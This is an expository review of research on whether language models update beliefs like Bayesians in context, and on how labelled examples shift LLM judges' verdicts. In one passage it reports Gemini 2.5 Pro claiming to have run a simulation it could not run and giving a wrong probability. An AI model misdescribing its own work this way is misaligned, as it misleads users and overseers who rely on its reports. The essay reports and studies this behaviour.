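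The tests covered three rules: the probabilities of an event and its negation must sum to one, a narrower event can't be more probable than a wider one that includes it, and rewording a question must not change the answer. Each rule had ten scenarios. When Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen2.5-32B answered each question in a separate conversation, they broke the rules in more than half of the scenarios for almost every combination of model and rule. When the related questions came in one conversation, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma. The rates were high partly because any discrepancy counted, however small, and the models sampled their answers with some randomness, so even a model with stable beliefs would sometimes fail.

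To test the updates themselves, Filbry and colleagues built a game called ProteinWorld. The prompt describes eight invented proteins, a prior over them, and the exact distributions of results for six experiments. The model picks an experiment, sees the result and states a new probability for each protein. In a smaller example with four proteins and equal priors, one measurement makes the leading protein 29 times as probable as its nearest rival, so the correct probabilities are 0.967 and 0.033. Gemma 4 31B, answering without reasoning, gave 0.643 and 0.357, a ratio of less than 2 to 1. The KL divergence between the correct and stated probabilities is 0.46 bits, more than 20 times the error per flip that Chlon and colleagues found for Qwen2.5-7B on long coin sequences. The mistake is typical of the stronger models, which often picked the right protein but gave it too much or too little probability,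 while weaker models did no better than guessing.

Filbry and colleagues' other game was Twenty Questions, in which the model tries to identify an animal. This game has no outside standard, so they tested whether each model's judgements were consistent with each other. They asked the model how likely each answer would be for a given animal, multiplied those probabilities, and compared the product with the model's judgement of whether the animal fitted all the answers at once.

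Without reasoning, all five models tested drifted far from the Bayesian posterior in both games after only a few observations. The errors hurt performance because the models also used these probabilities to choose the next question or experiment. The probability they placed on the true answer ended up at least 30 percentage points below that of a Bayesian player that chose its own experiments.

Reasoning before answering removed most of the error. On ProteinWorld, the three models with a reasoning mode came close to the exact posterior, and Gemma 4 31B matched the Bayesian player's success rate. In Twenty Questions, it stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions. The improvement in Twenty Questions is harder to interpret because the researchers used token probabilities for the models without reasoning, but used the probabilities that the reasoning models wrote in their answers.

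A harder version of ProteinWorld has no exact formula for the posterior, so it has to be estimated by simulation. In one example, Gemini 2.5 Pro described running a simulation, although it had no means of doing so, and gave a probability of 0.847 to a protein whose correct probability was 0.261. Once it could run Python code, it wrote a correct simulation and answered 0.266.

The negative conclusion therefore applies to models that answer immediately. Models do succeed when they reason first, but a model that writes out Bayes' rule and works through the arithmetic is following a known procedure, as a person might with pencil and paper. Its success tells us little about whether in-context learning is itself approximately Bayesian.

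### Why the two studies disagree

Gupta and colleagues showed models a sequence of outcomes and looked at how the models continued it. Text contains many sequences with a stable pattern, so next-token training gives a model much practice at continuing them. ProteinWorld instead describes the evidence in words and numbers, and a correct answer requires computing several probability densities. Without reasoning, the model has to do this with no written steps.

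The researchers also measured the models' beliefs differently, using next-token probabilities in the coin study and probabilities that the model wrote down in ProteinWorld. That can't be the whole explanation, though, because models without reasoning also did badly at Twenty Questions, where Filbry and colleagues used token probabilities.

The studies also differ in how far the Bayesian benchmark could be adjusted to match a model's predictions. Gupta and colleagues chose the discount $\gamma$ that best fit each model's predictions. Filbry and colleagues fixed the prior and the likelihoods on ProteinWorld in advance, which left nothing to adjust. A model could easily look Bayesian on the first test and fail the second. The second test better measures whether a model gives evidence the right weight, but it also requires arithmetic skill that learning from examples may not need.

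### How much evidence stands behind an answer

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured the weight of evidence directly in *Same Answer, Different Future*. They separate the content of a belief, which is what the model predicts now, from its weight, which is how many new observations the old evidence counts for. For example, Beta(8,4) and Beta(80,40) have the same content but different weights.

To measure the weight, Li and colleagues gave a model evidence with a share $\pi$ of heads, added $m$ new flips with a share $\kappa$ of heads, and fitted the new prediction with

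$$p_{\text{post}} = c + a\,\pi + S\,\kappa, \qquad w = m\,\frac{a}{S}$$

Here $a$ is how strongly the prediction still follows the old evidence, $S$ is how strongly it follows the new evidence, and $w$ is the weight of the old evidence. A Bayesian with a uniform prior who has seen $n$ old flips and $m$ new ones has $a = n/(n+m+2)$ and $S = m/(n+m+2)$, so $w = n$. For 64 old flips and 16 new ones, $a$ is 0.78, $S$ is 0.20 and $w$ is exactly 64.

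The prompt either listed all 64 flips or gave only the number of heads and tails. Both contain the same information about the coin, so a Bayesian would count either one as 64 observations. Across nine open models with 8 to 397 billion parameters, the models treated the listed flips as equivalent to between 20 and 53 observations, and the summary as equivalent to between 9 and 151. If half of the 64 flips were heads and 12 of 16 new flips are heads, the correct new prediction, ignoring the prior, is 0.55. A model that counts the old flips as 9 observations would predict 0.66, and one that counts them as 151 would predict 0.52. The largest models were no closer to 64 than the smallest.

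A model's current prediction did not show how far new evidence would move it. In six of the models, Li and colleagues picked out cases where the written-out flips and the summary led to almost the same estimate, then added the same 16 new flips to both. In five of the six, one estimate moved 1.6 to 2.5 times as far as the other. The estimate based on the summary moved farther in four of those models, and the one based on the written-out flips moved farther in the fifth.

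Their results also help explain why examples outweighed a stated bias in the coin study. When the share of heads among 64 written-out flips rose by 10 points, the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B raised its next-token probability of heads by 7.4 points. But when asked how many heads to expect in the next hundred flips, it raised its answer by only 0.2 points. Stating the rate instead changed the answer to the question but left the next-token probability almost unchanged. Measuring next-token probabilities, as Gupta and colleagues did, therefore makes examples appear more influential relative to statements. The gap was smaller in Li's larger models.

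The two studies disagree about recent evidence, however. Gupta and colleagues fitted a discount to the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B that implies a memory of about two flips. In Li's experiment, the model's next-token prediction did not respond to 16 new flips when they were on the same line as the 64 old ones, but did when they were on a separate line labelled as new. Whether this model overweights or overlooks recent flips seems to depend on layout.

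Li and colleagues propose that models keep no running count of evidence and instead re-estimate its weight from the text they attend to. When the researchers blocked Llama-3.1-8B's later positions from attending to the first 48 of 64 flips, the weight fell to 29% of its original value. The explanation also fits the results with reasoning, where three open models wrote down the old counts, added the new ones and answered from the total, even when they had miscounted. The models then weighted the 64 flips as 58 to 67 observations in either form.

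Three proprietary models did better than the open ones. With its reasoning switched off, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol treated 64 written-out flips as worth 67 to 72 observations, depending on the question, but a summary of them as worth only 39 to 49. Google's Gemini 4 Argon treated both forms as worth 58 to 64, though it still reasoned on 5% of prompts with reasoning switched off. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 treated both as worth 66, but its reasoning can't be switched off and it reasoned on nearly every prompt. So the best recent models can weigh this kind of evidence almost exactly. But coin flips are easy to count, whereas there is no obvious way to quantify the evidence that a graded example provides about a marking standard.

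### When the strong evidence comes first

Unlike coin flips, pieces of evidence in real cases also vary in strength. Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, took trials from the records of the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, and split each into separate pieces of evidence. Models acting as the court saw the evidence over three rounds, starting with either the most or the least incriminating pieces. By the end, the models had seen the same evidence in either order.

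All six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, convicted more often when the incriminating evidence came first, even when prompted to update as a Bayesian would. Cheng and colleagues interpret this as a primacy bias, in which strong early evidence leads a model to discount weaker later evidence, and compare it to motivated reasoning in people.

Their detailed figures don't establish this. After the first round, GPT-5 convicted in 87% of cases with the incriminating evidence first and 22% with it last, but by then it had seen different evidence in the two conditions, so a Bayesian's verdicts would differ too. Only the final round is a fair comparison. Cheng and colleagues also report that conviction rates dropped sharply when weak evidence followed strong, which is odd if the models were discounting the later evidence. The models may instead be averaging the evidence when they should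 accumulate it. If one piece of evidence multiplies the odds of guilt by 10 and the next by 1.5, a Bayesian who started at even odds goes from 91% to 94%, while a model that averages the strength of the two would become less sure. Some drop would be correct, though, if the later evidence pointed towards innocence.

### Wrong labels as a test of the prior

Examples with wrong labels give a model evidence that conflicts with its prior. Suppose a prompt contains film reviews labelled positive or negative, and a Bayesian assigns a prior probability of 0.998 to the labels having their usual meaning, 0.001 to their being swapped, and 0.001 to their being random. Under either of the first two hypotheses, one label in ten is a mistake.

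If every example has a swapped label, the Bayesian's probability that the next label will be swapped starts at 0.10 and rises to 0.17 after two examples, 0.77 after four and 0.90 after eight. A strong prior delays the switch, but the switch is fast once it begins, because each swapped label multiplies the odds of "swapped" against "usual" by nine.

With random labels, by contrast, the Bayesian's accuracy doesn't change. After 16 examples, half of them labelled correctly by chance, it assigns probability 0.78 to the labels being random. Its confidence in the usual label for a new review falls from 0.90 to 0.59, which worsens its log loss, but the usual label remains its best guess.

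*Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) found that giving the examples in a prompt random labels barely reduced accuracy across a range of tasks and models. A Bayesian with a strong prior would produce the same result, so it doesn't establish that models hardly learn from the labels, as many readers concluded. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (Kossen, Gal and Rainforth, 2024) examined probabilities as well as accuracy. It found that predictions almost always depend on the labels, though models struggle to overcome the preferences they acquired in pretraining.

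Swapping labels is a more demanding test than randomising them. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) explains that experimenters who randomise labels still count the original answer as correct, while those who swap them expect the model to learn the new relationship. *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently* (Wei et al., 2023) reports that small models ignored swapped labels while large ones could follow them. The Bayesian account doesn't obviously predict this, because a larger model should, if anything, be more certain of what "positive" means.

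Later results with small models are mixed. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that small models followed the swapped labels on about half of the reviews, 51.6% in one dataset and 52.6% in another. The Bayesian in the example passes through 50% between three and four examples, so a model that stayed near 50% after many consistent examples would be hard to reconcile with Bayes' rule. With two labels, no prediction can match both the true label and the swapped one, so the paper's finding that none did is not evidence that the models can't resolve the conflict, as it suggests. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* reports more positive results. On tasks such as detecting hate speech, every model tested learned swapped labels to some extent, including models with just over a billion weights and some without attention.

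*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) provides stronger evidence about the shape of the learning curve. It fits a formula for belief updating to the behaviour of a model given swapped labels on financial news, and the formula's predictions for held-out cases correlate with that behaviour at 0.96. The model learned the swap, but it needed many more examples than it did to adopt a persona, as one would expect if the labels' usual meanings have a strong prior. Under Bayes' rule, the tenth independent example should multiply the odds by as much as the first. According to Li and colleagues, however, evidence in this formula accumulates more slowly than the number of examples, so the tenth example counts for less than the first.

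Nobody appears to have published a swapped-label test of the latest frontier models on ordinary classification tasks, so it is unclear how far these results apply to them.

### Can training correct the weights?

Changing a model's weights can help it handle unusual labels. *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) swaps Yes and No in a task that asks whether a series of steps leads back to the starting point. The model did very poorly when it only had examples in the prompt. Fine-tuning worked much better, especially when the training data were also formatted as prompts with examples.

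That approach teaches one task at a time. A more general idea is to train a model to update like a Bayesian. *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) studied models that Qiu and colleagues had trained to recommend flights. In each of five rounds, the model recommends one of three flights and then learns which one the user preferred. It has to infer from these choices how much the user cares about price, duration, stops and departure time.

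Two versions of Gemma 2 9B differed only in the answers they were trained on. One was trained on the flights that users preferred, and the other on the recommendations of an exact Bayesian assistant, which were sometimes wrong. The version trained on the assistant's recommendations matched the assistant in 84% of cases, and the version trained on users' choices matched it in 69%. The original model was close to the 33% expected from guessing. Shuffling the earlier rounds made no significant difference to either trained model.

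The models learned less from true answers than from a fallible assistant's answers, although the theory behind next-token training implies that a model trained on enough true answers should also end up Bayesian. In early rounds, the user's choice often depends on preferences that the evidence hasn't yet revealed, so the true answer is a noisy guide to the best recommendation. The assistant's answer is always the best one given the evidence, so a model can probably learn from it with less data. The comparison also favours the Bayesian-trained model because it measures agreement with the assistant that the model learned to imitate.

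Tsvilodub and colleagues also trained linear readouts to recover each model's beliefs about the user from its activations, then applied an exact formula to those beliefs to choose a flight. For the Bayesian-trained model, this raised agreement only from 84% to 86%, so the model was already using nearly all the information the readouts could recover. For the other model, agreement rose from 69% to 78%, so its activations held information about the user that it didn't use in its recommendations.

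They also replaced part of each model's activations with those for a different belief, and scored how well the recommendations changed when they should and stayed the same otherwise. The Bayesian-trained model scored 77% and the model trained on true answers scored 52%, where chance is 50%. Giving the second model the first one's beliefs raised its score to only 61%, so the Bayesian training seems to have improved both the model's beliefs and how it uses them.

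Models without such training may represent their uncertainty without depending on that representation. In *Geometric Scaling of Bayesian Inference in LLMs*, Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025) gave pretrained models up to eight words labelled positive or negative. They found a direction in the activations that tracked the uncertainty an exact Bayesian would have. But removing that direction at single layers of a small model didn't make its updating correspondingly worse.

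## When should a judge's verdict change with its examples?

A judge's verdicts can reasonably change with its examples, because graded examples contain information about how to grade. An ideal Bayesian judge could learn from them what the criteria mean, how strict the grader is, and how common acceptable items are.

The earlier prompt asks whether a generated answer "matches" a reference. Examples might show that a match requires the same meaning but not the same words, which would change how the judge ranks the answers. They might show how vague an answer can be and still pass, which would move the cut-off without changing the ranking. Or they might only show that most answers pass, which should matter only when the answer itself leaves the judge in doubt.

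How much an example reveals about a grader's strictness depends on both the item and its label. Suppose strict graders accept 20% of vague answers, lenient graders accept 80%, and the two kinds are equally common. The judge should then give a vague answer a 50% chance of acceptance. After one accepted vague answer in the prompt, the chance for the next rises to 68%, by the same arithmetic as for the two coins in a bag. If the accepted answer were an exact match instead, the chance for a vague answer would stay at 50%, because both kinds of grader accept exact matches.

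Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, make a similar division for judges that label user requests as safe or unsafe. The judge has to work out what a request is about and how severe it is, and then apply a policy. They treat both steps as Bayesian updates, one prompted by explanations of unfamiliar terms and the other by the stated policy. Their scheme leaves out the base rate, the share of items that are acceptable. Bayes' rule gives it a separate place:

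$$\frac{p(\text{Yes} \mid x, D)}{p(\text{No} \mid x, D)} \;=\; \frac{p(x \mid \text{Yes}, D)}{p(x \mid \text{No}, D)} \;\times\; \frac{p(\text{Yes} \mid D)}{p(\text{No} \mid D)}$$

The left side is the odds of Yes for item $x$ given the examples $D$, and the verdict is Yes if those odds exceed one. The first factor on the right is the evidence from the item, which is how many times as common such an item is among acceptable answers as among unacceptable ones. The second is the base-rate odds.

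Examples that reveal the criteria or the strictness can change both factors, since a more lenient standard also makes more items acceptable. If the standard is already clear, the judge has only the base rate left to learn. Statisticians call a change in the base rate alone label shift, which *Conformal Bayes under Label Shift* (2026) defines as a change in how common each label is while the items within each label stay the same. The paper separately assumes that the labelled data represent the population they came from, and that assumption matters a great deal for judges.

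There is some evidence that language models keep the two factors roughly separate. *Generative Calibration for In-context Learning* (2023) tested GPT2-XL, an old model with 1.5 billion weights, on film reviews, with four labelled reviews in the prompt. The model's odds typically ranked a random positive review above a random negative one more than 95% of the time, whatever the mix and order of the labels. Its verdicts were much less reliable, because its overall tendency to answer "positive" moved with the majority label. So the mix of labels mostly shifted the cut-off. But most film reviews are plainly positive or negative, and ranking those well is only weak evidence that a model can rank the close cases, where a judge's verdicts change.

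### One vague answer, three sets of examples

Suppose people accept about 60% of answers in a task. This is close to the rates in the two datasets that Ahmad and colleagues used, where the human consensus (with a language model breaking ties) accepted 56.5% and 63.5%. Let the judge's prior on the acceptance rate be Beta(6,4), which has a mean of 0.6 and counts as ten examples. As with the coin, each Yes adds one to the first number and each No adds one to the second. The base-rate odds are the first number divided by the second.

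Before any examples, the odds of a Yes verdict are 6/4, or 1.50. Two Yes and two No examples bring them to 8/6, or 1.33. Three Yes and one No give 9/5, or 1.80, and one Yes and three No give 7/7, or 1.00.

Suppose the judge is grading "in the living room" against the reference answer "on the sofa", and answers this vague make up 12% of acceptable answers and 20% of unacceptable ones. The evidence from the item is then 0.12 / 0.20 = 0.6. With the balanced set, the odds of acceptance are 0.6 × 1.33 = 0.80, a 44% chance, so the verdict is No. With the set skewed towards Yes, the odds are 0.6 × 1.80 = 1.08, a 52% chance, so the verdict is Yes. Here, changing the label on one of the four examples is enough to change an ideal judge's verdict on the same answer.

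The base rate multiplies every item's odds by the same factor, so it shifts every item's log odds (the natural logarithm of the odds) by the same amount. Compared with the balanced set, the Yes skew adds 0.30 and the No skew subtracts 0.29. The change in probability depends on where the item starts. With the Yes skew, an item at 90% rises to 92% and one at 10% rises to 13%, but neither verdict changes. The Yes skew turns No into Yes only for items whose acceptance probability was between about 43% and 50% under the balanced set, and the No skew turns Yes into No only for items between 50% and about 57%.

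Nearly equal shifts in log odds can change very different numbers of verdicts. If 40 of 200 answers lie between 43% and 50%, and only 4 lie between 50% and 57%, the Yes skew raises the acceptance rate by 20 points and the No skew lowers it by 2. An evaluator who sees only acceptance rates therefore can't tell whether the judge responds more strongly to one skew or more answers lie near the cut-off on one side than the other.

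A weaker prior allows larger shifts. The table repeats the calculation for a uniform prior and for a prior that puts equal probability on acceptance rates of 20% and 80%. The last two columns give the range of acceptance probabilities under the balanced set for which the verdict changes.

| Prior on the acceptance rate | Odds, 2 Yes and 2 No | Odds, 3 Yes and 1 No | Odds, 1 Yes and 3 No | Yes skew turns No into Yes | No skew turns Yes into No |
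|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(6,4) | 1.33 | 1.80 | 1.00 | 43–50% | 50–57% |
| Beta(1,1), uniform | 1.00 | 2.00 | 0.50 | 33–50% | 50–67% |
| Either 20% or 80% | 1.00 | 3.25 | 0.31 | 24–50% | 50–76% |

With a Beta prior of any strength, going from two Yes examples to three multiplies the odds by less than 3, so the skew can't make the judge accept an item that started below 25%. Priors with two peaks don't have this limit. If the judge expects an acceptance rate of either 5% or 95%, the same change multiplies the odds by 18, which is enough for the judge to accept an item that started at 6%. That judge would be just as sensitive to the No skew, though. An evaluator who explains a large shift by an unusual prior is also committed to that prior's other predictions.

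The Beta model also implies that a less expected label should change the expected acceptance rate more. If that rate is $m$ and the prior carries the weight of $n$ examples, a Yes raises the rate by $(1-m)/(n+1)$ and a No lowers it by $m/(n+1)$. Starting from Beta(6,4), one Yes raises the rate by 3.6 percentage points, while one No lowers it by 5.5.

Real models show something similar. Tan, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Surprise Calibration for Better In-Context Learning*, added single examples to a fixed prompt in four classification tasks and estimated how readily the model then chose the positive class. The more a label surprised the model, the further its overall preference tended to move towards that label. However, they measured how surprising each label was for its particular item. That should affect the judge's estimate of the grader's strictness, while its estimate of the base rate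 should depend only on the label. If the judge gave an answer a 10% chance of acceptance and the example marks it Yes, the grader is probably more lenient than the judge assumed. The study doesn't separate shifts in strictness from shifts in the base rate, so the pattern is what one would expect from a Bayesian but doesn't show that the shifts were the right size.

### When the label balance should have no effect

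These calculations treat the examples as a random sample of graded items. Suppose instead that an evaluator decides in advance to show three Yes examples and one No. The balance would then be the same whatever the true acceptance rate, so the likelihood of that balance is constant, and multiplying the prior by a constant changes nothing:

$$p(\text{rate} \mid \text{balance}) \;\propto\; p(\text{balance} \mid \text{rate})\; p(\text{rate}) \;\propto\; p(\text{rate})$$

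With the Beta(6,4) prior, the base-rate odds stay at 1.50 for all three sets. Each time, "in the living room" has a 47% chance of acceptance, and the verdict is No.

Most prompts for judges are probably closer to this case than to a random sample. Ahmad and colleagues chose the balance of labels in their main example sets, and they used the same examples, all from one dataset, to judge answers from a second, so strictly the balance was not evidence of the acceptance rate in either dataset. They also note that people usually choose demonstrations as good cases or take them from a strong system's outputs, so most of the labels are Yes. A judge that treated such a set as a random sample would overestimate how many of a weaker system's answers are acceptable.

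Psychologists have tested whether people make this distinction. Hsu and Griffiths (2016), in *Sampling Assumptions Affect Use of Indirect Negative Evidence in Language Learning*, taught adults a small artificial language in which one verb appeared 18 times in one word order and never in another. One group learned the grammatical sentences from a speaker of the language. The other group classified sentences as grammatical or not and received feedback. Both groups saw the same sentences and learned which were grammatical. The first group overwhelmingly judged the verb ungrammatical in the missing word order, while most of the second group accepted it. A construction's absence from a speaker's sentences is evidence against it, but may mean nothing if somebody chose the sentences for an exercise. The second group also had to guess before each piece of feedback, so the source of the sentences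 may not explain the whole difference.

Examples can also be more informative when they are chosen deliberately. *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning* (Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths, 2014) studied learning from examples picked by a teacher. *The Intentional Selection Assumption* (Colantonio, Durkin and colleagues, 2021) describes models of this kind, in which the teacher picks the examples most likely to lead the learner to the right concept, and the learner assumes this and so rules out the alternatives quickly. An evaluator who chooses to include a vague answer marked No probably means that vague answers fail. So when the examples are illustrations, an ideal judge should ignore the label balance and infer more from the contents.

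A judge usually can't tell how its examples were chosen, and a Bayesian who is unsure should shift by an amount between zero and the full 0.30. An evaluator could test whether the judge treats the labels as evidence of the acceptance rate by adding a sentence saying that the examples are illustrations and that their labels don't reflect how often answers are acceptable. In an ideal judge, the effect of the label balance would then disappear. If it stayed the same, the judge would be following the labels for some other reason.

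The right shift is also zero when only the order of the examples changes and the order has no meaning. Three Yes verdicts and one No give odds of 9/5 in any order. Tan and colleagues found that models' predictions also tended to move away from the most recent labels, which they call anti-recency bias. No prior over acceptance rates can justify this bias, which could come from attention heads like those Gao and Gao found.

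A changed verdict alone neither proves nor refutes Bayesian behaviour. Suppose the verdict on "in the living room" changes from No to Yes when the evaluator replaces the balanced set with the Yes-skewed one. A Bayesian who assumes the examples are a random sample would make the same change, but one who knows that the evaluator fixed the balance would not, unless the new example revealed something about vague answers. An unchanged verdict is equally weak evidence, because a judge that ignores its examples would also keep its verdict. Probabilities across many items are more informative. If the judge has learned only about the base rate, the log odds of all the items should move by about the same amount, and shuffling the examples should not change them.

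### Why a small average error does not protect a verdict

Chlon and colleagues measure closeness to a Bayesian by the average KL divergence, but an evaluator usually cares about individual verdicts. Pinsker's inequality connects the two. For a Yes or No question, if the Bayesian gives Yes a probability of $b$ and the judge gives it $q$, then

$$|b - q| \;\le\; \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(b \,\|\, q)}$$

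with the divergence in natural-log units. A divergence of 0.02 bits is 0.0139 in those units, so the two probabilities can differ by up to 8.3 percentage points. Near 50% a judge can come very close to this limit: a Bayesian's 54% and a judge's 46% are only 0.0185 bits apart. Near 95%, the same 0.02 bits allows the judge to be only about 4.5 points too low. The measure is therefore most forgiving on the items where small errors change the verdict.

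Eight points is more than the whole effect of the Yes skew in the worked case. The skew moves an item at the edge of the affected range from 43% to 50%. A judge that ignored the skew and stayed at 43% would be only 0.016 bits from the Bayesian on that item, so an average divergence of 0.02 bits doesn't show that the judge responds to label balance at all.

Pinsker's inequality also applies to one prediction at a time, while published figures are averages. When Chlon and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B sequences of 256 coin flips, the average divergence was 0.020 bits and the model's probabilities differed from the Bayesian's by about 4 points on average. The largest gap was 24 points, which by the same inequality implies a divergence of at least 0.17 bits for that sequence, more than eight times the average. A judge with the same record would be fine for estimating the overall score of a thousand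 answers, as long as its errors weren't all in the same direction, but the average would offer little assurance to someone whose single answer the judge rejected.

### Does it matter whether a judge is coherent?

A coherent judge is one whose probabilities could all come from a single prior and Bayes' rule. The most practical argument for wanting a coherent judge is that its shifts would be predictable. In *Learning Source Structure*, researchers trained transformers on sequences in which each of 64 symbols stood for a pair of values that changed independently. They then scrambled which symbol stood for which pair. A Bayesian predictor that still assumed the old pairing would lose about 2.24 bits more per symbol than a predictor given the true source, however long the sequence. After 1,024 symbols, the transformer was losing 2.31 bits more. The researchers had calculated the 2.24-bit figure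 from the training data alone, before looking at the network.

Nobody can do that for a commercial judge, whose training data are unknown, but it may be possible to fit the prior from the judge's behaviour. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* asked the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B whether it would say various statements, after up to 128 examples of a persona answering Yes or No. The formula for the log odds of an answer that fits the persona is

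$$\text{log odds} = b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha}, \qquad N^* = \left(-\frac{b}{\gamma}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

Here $b$ is the prior log odds, $N$ is the number of examples, $\gamma$ is the strength of the evidence, and $N^*$ is the number of examples at which the persona's answer becomes the more probable one. If $b$ is −4 and $\gamma$ is 1, a Bayesian that counts every example in full ($\alpha = 0$) changes its answer after 4 examples. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the answer changes after 16. The formula's predictions had a correlation of 0.98 with the model's probabilities on held-out cases.

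This result is encouraging for anyone who wants to know in advance how many examples a judge needs. However, the held-out cases came from the same personas, with researchers pushing the model's activations by different amounts, and the formula describes average behaviour better than responses to single prompts. The result also weakens the argument for coherence, because the predictions were good even though the discount $\alpha$ departs from Bayes' rule. An evaluator therefore needs a stable rule, which may or may not be Bayesian.

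Coherence would also save evaluators work. Four examples have 24 possible orders and eight have 40,320. When the order has no meaning, a coherent judge would give the same verdict for all of them, so evaluators would need to test only one.

The third benefit, which Falck and colleagues emphasise, is that a coherent judge's uncertainty splits into a part that more examples would remove and a part that would remain. Suppose a judge gives a vague answer a 50% chance of acceptance because the grader may be strict or lenient, as in the earlier example. Its uncertainty is one bit. If examples established which kind of grader it was imitating, the chance would be 20% or 80%, leaving 0.72 bits, so more examples can remove at most 0.28 bits. A second judge might also give 50%, but because its examples already establish that this grader accepts half of all vague answers. More examples won't help that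 judge, though more information about each item might. In their drug trial, the corresponding choice is between recruiting more patients and learning more about each one, such as whether they have a genetic predisposition. Falck and colleagues argue that the split can't be made in a principled way without the martingale property, so the evaluator can't tell whether more examples are worth paying for.

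However, a judge can update coherently and still be wrong if its prior is bad. Alloula and colleagues found that safety judges mostly kept to their own idea of what is unsafe when the prompt gave a different policy, and they attribute this to rigid priors left by safety training. If they are right, a judge could follow Bayes' rule and still mislabel every request that the new policy covers. But an explicit policy is very strong evidence of what the evaluator wants, so a judge that disregards it may instead have failed to update, which would also give the evaluator wrong labels.

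Even a correct Bayesian shift can spoil an evaluation. Suppose an evaluator compares two systems and shows the judge four graded outputs from whichever system it is grading. Three of the stronger system's four examples are graded Yes, compared with one of the weaker system's. If both systems answer "in the living room", the ideal judge with the Beta(6,4) prior puts the probability of Yes at 52% for the stronger system and 37.5% for the weaker one, so it grades the same answer Yes for the first and No for the second. These are the best guesses given the information available, but the evaluator wanted to know which system gives better answers, and the systems' past records have changed the scores. For this purpose, a judge that ignored the base rate would be better, even though it would depart further from Bayesian inference.

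An incoherent judge may also agree with people on nearly every item, if few items are close enough for its inconsistencies to change a verdict. Evaluators can measure this agreement directly. With one of Ahmad and colleagues' balanced sets, the judge accepted 55.5% of the answers in a sample of 200, against 56.5% for the human consensus. The rates were close because 40 wrong acceptances nearly cancelled 42 wrong rejections, but the judge still disagreed with the consensus on 82 answers. No test of coherence could have revealed these errors, since a judge can be wrong about the same 82 answers whatever the order of its examples.

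Agreement with people is a better measure of a judge's quality than coherence, and an evaluator should go by agreement where the two conflict. But measuring agreement requires human labels, and the result applies only to the prompt and the kind of items tested. Coherence tests need no labels and can still give a lower bound on the error rate. If a judge gives opposite verdicts on 10% of items when someone shuffles its examples, one of the two verdicts on each of those items must be wrong, so its average error rate over the two orders is at least 5%.

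## How far do labelled examples move a judge's verdicts?

An ideal judge with a moderate prior changes few verdicts when one of its four examples switches label, and it responds about equally to examples skewed toward Yes and toward No. Two studies from November 2026 tested language models. One found a much larger shift, in only one direction. The other varied the examples' labels and contents separately, and found that labels and contents push verdicts in opposite directions.

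### Four examples and 200 fixed answers

Zhao, Wallace and colleagues reported in 2021 that GPT-3, used as a classifier, favoured whichever label was most common among its examples, an effect known as majority-label bias. Ahmad and colleagues tested whether it also affects judges, using Llama-3.1-8B to compare a system's answers to questions about videos with reference answers. They gave the judge only the text and instructed it to accept indirect as well as direct matches.

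They drew sets of four graded examples from NExT-QA, whose reference answers are often phrases, and used the same sets on MSVD-QA, where nearly all the answers are single words. For each dataset, the judge graded the same 200 answers with every set of examples, so only the examples could have changed its verdicts.

| Dataset | Examples | Judge accepted | People accepted | Wrong acceptances | Wrong rejections |
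|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NExT-QA | 1 Yes, 3 No | 58.0% | 56.5% | 33 | 30 |
| NExT-QA | 2 Yes, 2 No (first set) | 55.5% | 56.5% | 40 | 42 |
| NExT-QA | 2 Yes, 2 No (second set) | 55.0% | 56.5% | 33 | 36 |
| NExT-QA | 3 Yes, 1 No | 86.0% | 56.5% | 66 | 7 |
| MSVD-QA | 1 Yes, 3 No | 64.0% | 63.5% | 31 | 30 |
| MSVD-QA | 2 Yes, 2 No (first set) | 61.5% | 63.5% | 35 | 39 |
| MSVD-QA | 2 Yes, 2 No (second set) | 66.0% | 63.5% | 32 | 27 |
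| MSVD-QA | 3 Yes, 1 No | 83.0% | 63.5% | 52 | 13 |

With the balanced and No-skewed sets, the judge's acceptance rate stayed within 2.5 points of the human consensus. With the Yes-skewed set, it exceeded the consensus by 29.5 points on NExT-QA and 19.5 points on MSVD-QA.

The total number of errors hardly changed. On NExT-QA the judge made 73 errors with the Yes-skewed set, compared with 82 and 69 for the two balanced sets. The skew replaced wrong rejections with wrong acceptances, so an evaluator who tracked only the rate of agreement with people would have missed this shift.

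The judge also remained about as good at telling acceptable answers from unacceptable ones. With the Yes-skewed set on NExT-QA, its odds of saying Yes were 4.8 times as high for answers that people accepted as for answers they rejected. With the balanced sets, the ratios were 2.0 and 3.5. On MSVD-QA, the ratio was 3.5 with the skewed set, and 2.4 and 4.7 with the balanced sets. We would expect this if the skew, like a change in the base rate, moved the judge's cut-off without changing how it ranked the answers.

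The shift looks too large for an ideal judge, though. With the Beta(6,4) prior, the Yes skew changes verdicts only on answers that had a 43–50% chance of acceptance under a balanced set. About 31% of NExT-QA answers would have to fall in that range to produce the shift. A weaker prior widens the range, and a small judge that is often unsure might have many answers in it. Strictly, an ideal judge should have ignored the balance, because Ahmad and colleagues chose it themselves.

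### Why did only one skew matter?

Ahmad and colleagues suggest that the judge already leans towards acceptance, so examples skewed towards Yes add to that lean, while examples skewed towards No must first cancel it. Their figures give little support for this, because with balanced examples the judge's acceptance rate ranged from 2.0 points below the human consensus to 2.5 points above it.

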